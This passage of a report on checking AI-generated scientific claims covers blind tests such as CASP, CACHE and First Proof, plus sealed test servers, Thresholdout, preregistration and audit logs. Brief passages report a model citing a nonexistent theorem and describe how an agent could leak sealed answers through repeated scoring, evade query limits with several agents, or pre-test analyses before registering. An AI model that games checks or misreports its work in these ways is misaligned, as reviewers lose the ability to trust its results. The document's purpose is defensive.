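The correction also requires real measurements. If a sibling model supplied the "true" labels and made all the same mistakes as Model A, the correction would be zero, and the researcher would report 40% with a very small margin of error. The same would happen if A-Lab software trained on the predicted structures decided which predictions had come true. Developers can also accidentally make the correction too small by tuning the model on the measured articles, because its errors will then be smaller on those articles than on others.

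Even when all these conditions hold, the method corrects averages and comparisons, not individual cases. It could estimate what share of a database's predicted crystals a laboratory could make, but not which ones. If the model's output is "stable" for every entry in a list, that output cancels out of the formula, and the estimate is just the success rate among the compounds that chemists have tried.

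## Blind tests on results nobody has seen yet

Real measurements can correct a biased model, but the people who make the predictions often also decide what to measure, how to score it and which scores to publish. In a blind prospective test, other people make those decisions. Structural biologists have run such a test every two years since 1994, and chemists and mathematicians have more recently created their own.

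### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Laboratories measure the shape with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, then release it in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, uses the time before that release. The procedure, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, runs like this:

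1. Laboratories tell the CASP organisers about structures they have not yet published.
2. The organisers release only the sequence of amino acids in each protein.
3. Research groups submit predicted structures by a deadline.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures, using standard measures and without knowing who made which prediction.
5. The assessors publish rankings and describe where the methods failed.

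In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 research groups made over 128,000 submissions for 101 targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). The targets came from 56 groups in 15 countries, so no entrant could have arranged an easy set.

Entrants may submit up to five structures per target, and assessors can score either the first one or the best of the five (*Boosting AlphaFold Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction through MSA Engineering* mostly reports the first). Scoring the best of five brings back a mild form of the best-of-many problem, because a real user doesn't have the correct structure to compare them with. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in 2024 the leading groups had a smaller lead on protein complexes when only first submissions counted, because they were not much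 better than others at recognising their own best structure.

### What CASP showed about AlphaFold

CASP's main measure for a single protein, GDT_TS, scores how closely the predicted chain follows the measured one, from 0 to 100. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 raised the median of the best scores above 90. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say this largely solved structure prediction for single proteins, with accuracy often comparable to experiment. The claim was convincing because AlphaFold2 could not have trained on the structures it was asked to predict.

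Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. The assessors think most predictions now match the measurements to within measurement error. In three cases, the predictions helped an assessor suggest improvements to the measured structure. Large proteins remain harder to predict. Of the 21 targets or parts of targets with a best score below 90, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids.

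The later rounds also mapped where this success stops:

- **Protein complexes.** Accuracy jumped in 2022, but in 2024 even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half the targets to high accuracy. Three of the eight targets in which an antibody or similar molecule grips another protein had poor scores.
- **RNA.** On 42 targets, deep learning did no better than traditional methods, and nearly all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already available.
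- **Proteins with several shapes.** The assessors counted partial successes on five of ten targets. Only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate.
- **Drug-like molecules.** AlphaFold3 placed about half the molecules within one ångström of their measured position, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider a realistic standard for chemists. Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were much worse.

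For binding strength, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement (Kendall's tau) was 0.42. If no two molecules tie, a method with that score orders a random pair correctly 71% of the time, which is (1 + 0.42)/2, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the entrants the measured structures did not help, so the weakness was in estimating strength rather than finding the position.

The drug test was blind but fairly easy. The proteins were well-known drug targets, and the Protein Data Bank already held structures of many of them with similar molecules attached, so the hidden answers could resemble public ones even though models couldn't copy them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which such methods were dramatically less accurate on new kinds of complex.

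CASP also tests how well methods estimate the accuracy of predicted structures. For each of 24 targets, entrants had to pick the most accurate structures from about 8,000 computed ones. AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates did better than the independent methods. The assessors scored the estimates against measured structures, so the validation was not circular.

### Drug candidates bought from a catalogue

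CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, tests whether software can find molecules that bind to a disease-related protein. In *CACHE Challenge #3* (2026), Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues describe a round on Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein that helps the virus resist the immune system. Applicants scored one another's proposed methods without knowing whose they were. Twenty-three teams then each chose up to 100 molecules from the catalogue of the chemical supplier Enamine. The organisers bought and tested all 1,739 of the chosen molecules that Enamine managed to make.

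The first assay left 302 molecules that either seemed to bind or gave unclear readings. Retesting at three doses cut these to 166, and a second technique, which detects binding on the surface of a chip, confirmed 28. A laboratory that stopped after the first assay could have reported a hit rate of up to 17%, compared with the confirmed rate of 1.6%.

Teams with a hit could then choose up to 50 similar molecules to check that the first result was not due to chance. A committee of industry scientists judged the evidence for each hit and its novelty. The organisers had asked for new kinds of molecule, and over 85% of the submissions qualified. But 27 of the 28 confirmed hits contained a ring structure also found in earlier Mac1 binders. The one clearly new molecule remains unconfirmed because its team did not choose closely similar molecules for the follow-up.

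Only nine of the 23 teams found any hits. With about 76 molecules per team and a 1.6% chance of a hit per molecule, about 16 teams would be expected to find at least one by luck. The hits were more concentrated than equal skill would predict, although a team that picked several similar molecules could get several hits from one good idea. Seventeen teams used machine learning, but four of the seven best workflows relied only on physics-based methods. One of the seven used molecules that online gamers had designed. Herasymenko and colleagues conclude that machine learning helps but does not consistently outperform physics-based methods.

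Every molecule tested came from one of the teams, so the design lacked a random comparison group. Testing a few hundred molecules drawn at random from the catalogue would have shown how much better than chance the teams did.

Other rounds were also difficult:

| Round | Target | Teams | Molecules bought for the first stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Coronavirus helicase | 23 | 1,957 | 0.7% hit rate |
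| 3 | Coronavirus Mac1 | 23 | 1,739 | 1.6% hit rate |
| 4 | CBLB, a cancer immunotherapy target | 23 | 1,688 | One clearly new hit with strong evidence |

The second-round figures come from Steinmann Group's *CACHE Challenge #2* (2025), and the fourth-round figures come from CACHE's screening summary and results page. In the first round, 23 teams looked for molecules that bind to a Parkinson's-related protein with no known binders, according to Steinmann Group's *CACHE Challenge #1* (2024). One team found a single hit, then four possible relatives of it, and a second kind of test partly confirmed only one of the team's molecules (*Cache*).

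The fifth round went better. CACHE reported that nine of 24 teams found convincing binders for MCHR1, a protein involved in metabolic disorders. Chemists already knew of over 3,000 molecules that bind to it, which may have helped. Conscience's *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR* (2026) highlights five top teams and the variety of their methods.

### The 2025 antiviral challenge

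Besides binding to its target, a drug must reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body and avoid harming the patient. In early 2025, ASAP Discovery, an antiviral research consortium, joined the benchmarking platform Polaris and the OpenADMET project to test predictions of these properties in a competition. The data came from ASAP's work on drugs against the coronaviruses SARS-CoV-2 and MERS-CoV. The measurements already existed, but entrants had never seen them.

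Health Tech World's *Global AI challenge tests Covid drug discovery* (2025) reports that 66 teams took part. According to OpenADMET, the challenge ran from 13 January to 10 March, and teams could enter any of three contests. In one, they predicted how strongly each molecule blocks an enzyme the virus needs. In another, they predicted where the molecule sits in that enzyme. The third covered five properties, such as how quickly liver preparations break the molecule down. Polaris' *Unblinded Dataset for the ADMET challenge* lists 39 final submissions for the third contest. The organisers released the answers and the scoring code afterwards, so anyone can recalculate the results.

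Teams could submit as often as they liked, but Polaris' *antiviral potency 2025* states that only each team's last entry would count. This stops a team from claiming the best of many entries, as long as it doesn't see its earlier scores.

A blind test can still overstate a method's accuracy if its scoring is lenient. The position contest counted a prediction as correct if it was within two ångströms of the measured position (Polaris' *antiviral ligand poses 2025*). Some of those successes would be failures by the one-ångström standard that Kryshtafovych and colleagues prefer.

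### Sealed answers in mathematics

Mathematicians can't test an AI system against a future measurement, but they can test it on questions whose proofs they have kept private. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses questions whose answers its contributors have found but not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted the first ten questions in *First Proof* in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could enter, and nobody checked how much human help the systems had. OpenAI writes in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people.

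The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe. Each system received ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names, and two or three specialists refereed each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The third batch, whose results came out on 14 October, followed a similar plan, with referees scoring correctness from −1 to 1. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for all five systems:

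| System | Main model | Correct, June 2026 | Correct, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (academic team) | OpenAI models | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone | GPT-5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 7 |
| Moonshot (University of California, Los Angeles) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | – |
| MerLean (academic team) | GPT-6 Astra | – | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 3 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | – |
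| Humanize (open-weight model) | Kimi K3 | – | 0 |

ProofCouncil would probably have scored seven in June if it had not lost one problem to a server error. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore reports the best system's score as "six or seven".

The referees' reports show why specialists need to mark such work. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro based its solution to a geometry problem on a theorem nearly identical to the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. On another problem, the same model misquoted a result as holding everywhere when it holds almost everywhere, an error the organisers note a non-expert would struggle to spot. Referees often found that solutions explained the routine steps in detail but gave little explanation of the hard ones.

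Wrong answers carried no penalty in June, but in October First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to discourage low-confidence answers. Siege submitted only five solutions, of which three were correct. ProofCouncil got two more correct answers than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost $1,888 compared with $36.

Ten problems are too few to rank the leading systems. If the problems were a random sample, a score of nine out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate between about 56% and almost 100%, and a score of seven with a rate between about 35% and 93%. Scores may also have improved since June because the problems were easier, although each October problem was solved by at least one system, which was not true in June.

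### Blind scores and earlier claims

Few methods have both a blind and a retrospective score for the same task. Most generative AI tools for drug design have only been evaluated on computers, according to *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery*. A rare exception is SMILES-RNN, whose developers found that eight of nine molecules it designed bound to their target. That rate is far higher than CACHE's 1.6%, but the target, the adenosine A2A receptor, is one that chemists know well. CACHE's rate also includes every participant's failures, whereas a team whose nine molecules had all failed might not have published.

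The choice of molecules can also skew retrospective tests of docking software, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. These tests mix known binders with decoys, molecules presumed not to bind. In one widely used collection, the decoys tended to carry a different electric charge from the binders, so software could score well by sorting molecules by charge. Its successor's binders were stronger than those a real search usually finds (*An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery*). Neither flaw would help an entrant find a new binder for CACHE.

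On 6 October, OpenAI released claimed results on 372 open problems in mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculate that this is about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 are full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems tried. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, and solving 6% of 4,000 open problems would still be extraordinary. But a reader who saw only the 372 results could not have estimated how likely the model's next attempt was to succeed.

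A test also stops being blind once the answers are out. Another mathematics system, Ansatz, attempted the October First Proof problems offline after the solutions had been published, and a language model compared its results with those solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. Ansatz's scores should not be ranked alongside First Proof's.

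### Clinical trials of AI-designed drugs

The decisive blind test for a drug is a randomised trial. Researchers register the dose and the outcome they will measure in advance, then choose at random which patients get the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know which treatment each patient received. Regulators usually require randomised trials before they approve a medicine.

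The best-known case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China received either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of the drug for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

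This is better evidence than any cell experiment, but it is preliminary. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped. The trial was mainly meant to check safety, and the striking figure comes from the best of three schedules. A larger trial that fixes that schedule in advance would give stronger evidence.

We can learn little about AI-designed drugs in general from one drug. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted the outcomes of such molecules up to the end of 2023. Between 80% and 90% had succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's historical average. In phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, the rate was about 40%, close to the historical average. But only ten molecules had reached that result, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%. One possible explanation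 for the pattern is that AI helped chemists design safer, better-behaved molecules but did not yet help them choose which biological mechanism to target. But companies also decide which molecules enter trials, and they may have started with well-understood targets.

### What blind tests cost and what they miss

Blind tests are slow and take up the time of scarce experts. First Proof needed about thirty specialists to judge 39 solutions in June, and by October OpenAI had replaced the model that was tested. CASP's 2024 overview appeared in November 2025. A blind score therefore often applies to a system that its developers have already replaced, while an AI agent can produce new claims every hour.

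The organisers' choice of problems also affects the result. First Proof takes only problems that people have already solved, with short proofs (at most 8 pages in June and 12 in October). In June, the organisers tried the candidate problems on several AI models first and dropped two whose answers followed easily from published work. This screening makes the test harder than a random sample of research questions, but the restriction to solved problems with short proofs makes it easier, since mathematicians rarely know in advance that such a proof exists. First Proof doesn't test whether a system can invent a good conjecture, and its organisers say they don't yet know how to test that. One remedy for hand-picking is to draw problems at random, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does with conjectures from recent papers.

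Blind tests can also be easier than real research. Until 2024, CASP told entrants how many copies of each protein a complex contained, which a working biologist may not know. In 2024 the organisers withheld this information at first, but many groups still worked it out for about 70% of targets, usually from related complexes.

Secrecy can fail in several ways. A chatbot's provider might keep a question and its answer, so First Proof's contributors had to keep their problems away from AI systems, except through a service that stores no data. Three of the five systems in October could search the web. Even a problem that stays secret may closely resemble published work. In June, three systems solved a problem about folded strips by adapting the author's published proof of a similar result. One followed it line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. The solutions were mathematically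 acceptable, but they show skill at adapting a known argument rather than finding a new one.

In some fields, new results arrive too slowly for blind tests to be practical. If each row of Muchlinski's civil-war test set is one country in one year, collecting a new set of that size would take nearly five years. Other questions, such as why a past war began, will never have an unseen result to test against.

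### What a blind test needs

A laboratory that wants to test an AI system's claims can copy most of CASP's design on a small scale. Even one blind repeat can raise the share of true claims a great deal, as the earlier calculation showed. Five elements do most of the work:

- **Fixed, dated predictions.** An outside party should hold a timestamped copy of every prediction before anyone sees a result. Nobody can then tune a method to the answers or reword a vague hypothesis to fit them.
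- **Independent scoring.** People with no stake in the result should take or check the measurements, without knowing who made each prediction. This guards against circular validation and against generous readings of unclear data, such as a faint signal in a first assay.
- **A simple baseline.** CASP ran a traditional docking program alongside the AI entries, and First Proof tested OpenAI's model with a single prompt. Without a comparison like these, an easy test looks like a skilful system.
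- **A full count of attempts.** CACHE reported on all 1,739 molecules, so the reader can see that 28 hits came with 1,711 failures. A company that reports only its hits may have been lucky, and nobody can tell how lucky.
- **A stated domain.** The organisers should say in advance which cases the test represents, including how closely they resemble published ones. AlphaFold2's score on single proteins was a poor guide to how deep learning would do on RNA, and a laboratory that relied on it there would have trusted mostly wrong structures.

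## Sealed test data, preregistration and activity logs for AI-run studies

A laboratory that cannot wait for a community blind test can still protect its own studies by keeping the test data where the AI agent cannot read them, settling the study plan before the agent sees any results, and recording what the agent does. These safeguards guard against different errors, and a careless or dishonest laboratory can follow each one only superficially.

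### Test data behind a server

When a separate party seals the test data, the agent sends its predictions or code to a server that holds the answers, and the server returns only a score. The agent can't train on records it never receives or use them to fill gaps in its training table. But the party has to seal the data before anyone prepares it. If a hospital first fills in missing blood pressures using all its records and then seals 20% of them, the sealed records already contain information from the training records.

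Even a score alone can reveal the sealed answers. If an agent changes one prediction at a time on a test of 400 patients and checks whether the score rises or falls, it learns one diagnosis per submission and can score 100% after about 400 submissions. Servers therefore limit submissions or return less detailed results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method for agents that improve themselves against a reused test. The server reports only whether it accepts each new version, and the method divides a fixed allowance for error among all the sequences of answers the agent could receive.

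The simplest rule is to use the sealed data once. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, ran three searches in which Claude Code looked for a better way to combine professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent could edit only one script. A fixed program scored each version on forecasts for 2000 to 2016, and the agent logged the result. After 661 experiments, Shin assembled the figures for 2017 to 2025 and scored each search's final method once. In the table, a score of 1 means the method did as well as a simple average of the forecasts, and lower is better.

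| Search | Experiments | Error, 2000–2016 | Error, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three methods lost accuracy on the later data, and the third became worse than the simple average. The third had scored better than the first during the search, so choosing between them by search score would have picked the wrong one. The later period has only 36 quarters, and the two methods that still beat the average had p-values of about 0.18 and 0.13, so their success could be luck too.

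### Thresholdout

Throwing away sealed data after one use is expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* introduced an algorithm called Thresholdout, which lets an analyst consult the same sealed data many times but reveals a sealed score only when the analyst seems to have overfitted the training data. The server's operator first chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. The server then works as follows:

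1. It adds a random number to $T$ to get a working limit.
2. For each classifier the analyst submits, it computes the accuracy on the training data and on the sealed data.
3. It adds a fresh random number to the working limit and compares the result with the gap between the two accuracies.
4. If the gap is within the limit, it returns the training accuracy, which the analyst already knew.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the sealed accuracy plus a little random noise, deducts one from the budget and draws a new working limit.
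6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The random numbers come from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked at zero. Its scale is $2\sigma$ in the first step, $4\sigma$ in the third and $\sigma$ in the fifth. Here is an invented run with a threshold of 4 percentage points, a noise level of 0.25 points and a budget of 2:

| Submission | Training accuracy | Sealed accuracy | Gap | Limit with noise | Server's answer | Budget left |
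|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 1.0 | 3.8 | 80.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 80.5% | 7.5 | 5.2 | 80.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 84.0% | 80.7% | 3.3 | 4.2 | 84.0% | 1 |
| 4 | 91.0% | 79.5% | 11.5 | 2.5 | 79.2% | 0 |
| 5 | 86.0% | not consulted | – | – | none | 0 |

The second and fourth classifiers had overfitted the training data, and the server corrected their accuracy estimates. The third answer was 3.3 points too high because Thresholdout tolerates errors up to roughly the threshold. A laboratory should therefore use the answers to guide its work and measure the final accuracy on other data.

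The researchers tested the algorithm, Thresholdout, on 20,000 artificial records, half for training and half sealed. Each record had 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst who used both halves to pick 500 promising variables got an apparent accuracy of over 63% on the sealed half. With Thresholdout, the analyst's classifier did not overfit the sealed half.

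The mathematical guarantee is much harder to satisfy. To keep 100 answers all within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability, on a budget of 10, the published formula requires about 55 million records. The researchers say they did not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and the simulation worked with far fewer records. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) notes the further drawback that the operator must fix the number of questions and the budget in advance. That is awkward for a person exploring data over several years but easy for an agent, whose limits can be set in code.

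A limit on queries to sealed test data works only if it applies to the total from all users. If each account has its own limit, a laboratory can get around it by opening ten accounts, or by running ten agents that share their scores in a common folder.

### What the model already knows

An agent's training text can also contain information about sealed data, even if the agent never opens the file. Recent text describes the collapse of Europe's economy in 2020, so a language model trained on it may write a forecasting method that suits such a shock. Shin's two successful methods still beat the simple average when he left out the 2020 quarters, but the training text may have covered the other years as well. Shin calls this kind of test a guardrail rather than proof.

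Many datasets have a public part for training and a sealed part for testing. It does no harm if the agent's underlying model was trained on the public part, since the agent was free to use those records anyway, unless the public part reveals information about the sealed part, for example because the same patients appear in both. The model's training data may also have included other people's solutions. In that case, the sealed score would still measure the method's accuracy, but it would exaggerate how well the agent does on unsolved problems. Luo and colleagues avoided this by inventing a task. For real questions, data that did not exist when the model was trained give the same protection.

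### Fixing the plan before the agent sees outcomes

Preregistration means publicly committing to a hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting data. It closes off most forking paths, because the researcher can no longer choose whichever analysis gave the best result.

Software can enforce a preregistered plan when an agent does the work. *CONFIRM* (2026) describes such a system for brain imaging. The agent turns a question into a machine-readable plan, and the system checks that the plan is complete. Before reading any outcomes, the system locks the plan and computes its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. In an example about shrinkage of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in Alzheimer's disease, the plan fixes which effect to estimate, which variables to adjust for and which groups of patients to use. Ordinary code then calculates every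 number, and the language model only drafts the summary.

The plan also needs a stopping rule. Suppose an agent compares two useless treatments and checks the results at ten evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. It will report a difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Planning a single analysis of the first 1,000 patients keeps the rate at 5%.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies in which AI systems take the place of human subjects. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for handling refused or garbled answers, and how many prompts they tried beforehand. If the design will depend on a pilot, they write down the rule first, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. To show why such detail matters, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment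 on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to sway an estimate. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

People can also undermine a study's plan by asking the agent for another analysis after seeing the results of the first. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes software that hides the final estimates from the lead researcher until they have chosen the question and approved the method.

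The evidence that preregistration works comes mostly from studies run by people. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered research reported smaller effects and more null results than other work. Less selective reporting would explain that, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful to begin with. AI-run studies have little track record so far. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) presents Brain Researcher, a platform that can seal a plan before a run. Its developers sealed one for a public demonstration, but not for any of their three projects with outside collaborators, who had set out their hypotheses in their own protocols.

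A preregistered plan can help readers even when a study departs from it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) discloses that some parts of its experiment had fewer runs than registered and that one statistic was chosen after a surprising result. Readers can check both changes against the plan.

### Why a timestamp proves little

Some economists see no point in preregistering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments need it more, because nobody sees the ones a researcher discards. But when experiments are quick and cheap, a timestamp is also weaker evidence that the plan came before the results. A timestamped plan for a large survey is convincing because the researchers could hardly have done the survey already. An agent can try a hundred analyses in the morning, register the best one at noon and run it again in the afternoon. The timestamp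 will be genuine and the agent will have followed its plan, but the p-value will be no more meaningful than if there had been no plan. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose earlier trials, though she acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie.

Some timestamps are weak evidence that a plan came before the results. The researchers behind *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* and *Layered Mutability* (2026) kept their plans in their own code repositories, and both teams admit that this is weaker than using an independent registry. The *Layered Mutability* team corrected its pass/fail script 42 seconds after the script gave its result. The correction made the test harder to pass, but the team could have made it easier just as quickly.

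Testing the plan on outcomes that become available only after registration solves the problem, because the agent can't have tried its analysis on them. A data owner could publish everything except the outcomes, collect the plans, and then release the outcomes. Where that isn't possible, the plan can specify data from next year's survey or the next thousand patients.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adapts this idea for studies that use a language model to take measurements. For example, a nutritionist might ask a model which of two food diaries contains fewer calories, and reword the prompt until the answers suggest that a diet worked. Under the paper's protocol, the nutritionist registers the prompt and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the study on the first qualifying model to be released.

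They tested the protocol on two tasks where there was no real effect to find, trying 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. In one task, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The other used food diaries from people who had received no treatment. When a combination produced a false result on one model, it did not do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, reproduced only one of seven false results.

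The percentages are less impressive than they look. In the diary task, Thomas and colleagues counted a false result whenever a model judged the second day lower in calories for at least 53% of 100 pairs. Random guessing reaches that threshold 31% of the time, so about 69% of chance results would disappear on the next model anyway. They chose a low threshold on purpose, to detect small manipulations. At the 59% that a conventional significance test would require, guessing succeeds less than 5% of the time. A lenient test still lets many false claims through on fresh data, even though fresh data remove the benefit of searching.

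A laboratory can defeat even this protocol by registering twenty plans and publishing only the one that succeeded, so readers need to see every plan it registered.

### What an auditor can find in the logs

An audit trail is a complete, tamper-evident record of a study's data, code, prompts and results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that without one, an AI reviewer could not detect a paper whose supporting experiments were all invented.

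In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much a project's logs and code help in detecting faults. They collected 200 research projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
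|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of accuracy measure | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting whichever attempt tested best | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance. Adding the logs and code raised its F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the auditor finds most of the faults and most of the faults it reports are real.

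The result supports publishing logs and code together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers planted some of the faults, including the leaks, by editing the code and then the logs to match. An accidental leak might leave fainter traces. In practice, most projects may not have a given fault. If 10% had it, and the auditor kept its average detection rate of 78% and its false-alarm rate of 30%, only about 22% of its alarms would be correct. The alarms could still help people decide which projects to read first.

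How a log is organised also seems to matter. In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent*, researchers altered 25 claims to exaggerate the results and asked audit agents to find them. The auditors were less accurate with records from Kosmos, or from an ordinary coding agent that left a single unstructured folder, than with DiscoveryAgent's own records. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran this comparison, but they used the same auditing set-up for each system.

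### Gaps, privacy and the reader's time

A complete log of one run doesn't show whether other runs were left out. A laboratory could run an agent ten times with slightly different prompts, delete nine of the logs and publish the tenth in full. Including a hash of the previous entry in each log entry exposes later deletions within a log, but not the deletion of a whole log. An outside registry could number every run when it starts, so that a deleted log would leave a gap in the numbers.

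Log entries can also be wrong. Shin saved every version of the agent's script, so others can rerun an attempt instead of trusting its recorded score. The log showed that all three searches drifted into combining the forecasting method with others, which the final scores could not show. The instructions had told the agent not to do this, but they also encouraged bolder ideas if progress stalled. The rules let the software detect any change to the scoring program, so the agent could not alter it, but nothing similar enforced the instruction against combining methods.

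Privacy makes it difficult to publish activity logs in full. An agent that prints a few hospital records to see what the columns mean has copied patients' details into its log. Logs can also contain passwords and unpublished ideas. If the hospital deletes these passages, readers can't tell what else it removed. It would be better to publish the log's hash, keep the original at the hospital and let an outside auditor read it there. Promising to share logs on request is less reliable, because researchers have rarely kept such promises about data.

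Someone also has to read the activity logs. The experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* comprised 30,820 scored tasks, which would take one person about 13 working weeks to review at one minute each. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that a detailed record is worth having only if it reduces reviewers' work, and proposes measuring how long reviewers take to find unsupported claims with and without it.

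### Claims that can be checked one at a time

Linking each claim directly to its support can save the reader time. Ma (2026), in *Toward an Engineering of Science*, proposes publishing a "blueprint" alongside each paper, a diagram whose boxes contain claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and whose arrows show which boxes support or contradict others.

For the imaginary hospital, one claim might be that the classifier correctly classifies 78% of new patients. The evidence is its score on 1,000 test patients, and one assumption is that none of those patients appears in the training data. A clerk who knows no machine learning could check that assumption by comparing two lists of patient numbers, while a diabetes specialist checked the diagnoses. The paper might mention the assumption in half a sentence of its methods section, or leave it out.

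Software can check the diagram's structure, but it can't judge whether the evidence is good. For example, it warns if an author marks a claim as supported but has attached nothing to it, or if two claims support only each other. Authors assign the labels themselves, so an agent could mark every piece of evidence "verified" without checking any of it. Ma has built a prototype but describes the saving in reviewers' time as an untested hypothesis.

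Some evidence comes from a related system, XCIENTIST, which requires its agents to link claims to sources, code and experiments. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that claims did not match what they cited in 3.6% to 16.7% of cases, depending on the task and the kind of link, and that three other systems had higher rates. The developers did this audit themselves, and a claim can match its experiment even when the experiment is wrong.

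In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) have an agent write its argument in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so a person reads only the assumptions and the conclusion. They tried this with two agents on four simple problems, such as when to add salt to heating water. Both agents reached acceptable answers on all four. People had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines in the final proofs, about 13%.

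The remaining lines contain the difficult decisions. In one problem, someone draws ten black balls from a box of 50, knowing that the black share of similar boxes averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under one common model, the next ball has about an 82% chance of being black if the 0.1 describes the boxes themselves, and about 84% if it describes the process that fills them. Lean would accept a correct proof of either answer. It would also accept a proof that assumes its own conclusion, much as GPT-5.5 Pro's geometry solution for First Proof did, so the person reading the assumptions has to notice.

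## How medicine regulators judge evidence from computer models

A laboratory could seal its data, register its plans and keep every log for each of an AI agent's findings, but most findings don't justify the expense. Medicine regulators had to decide how much checking is enough long before AI agents existed, because companies were sending them results from computer simulations. Using an approach borrowed from engineering, they judge a model for one stated use and ask for more evidence when the decision depends heavily on the model or when a wrong decision would do more harm.

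### A standard for simulated medical devices

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for computer models of medical devices. Engineers verify a model by checking that the software solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking that the equations describe the real device. The standard depends on the model's context of use, which is the specific role its output plays in answering a specific question.

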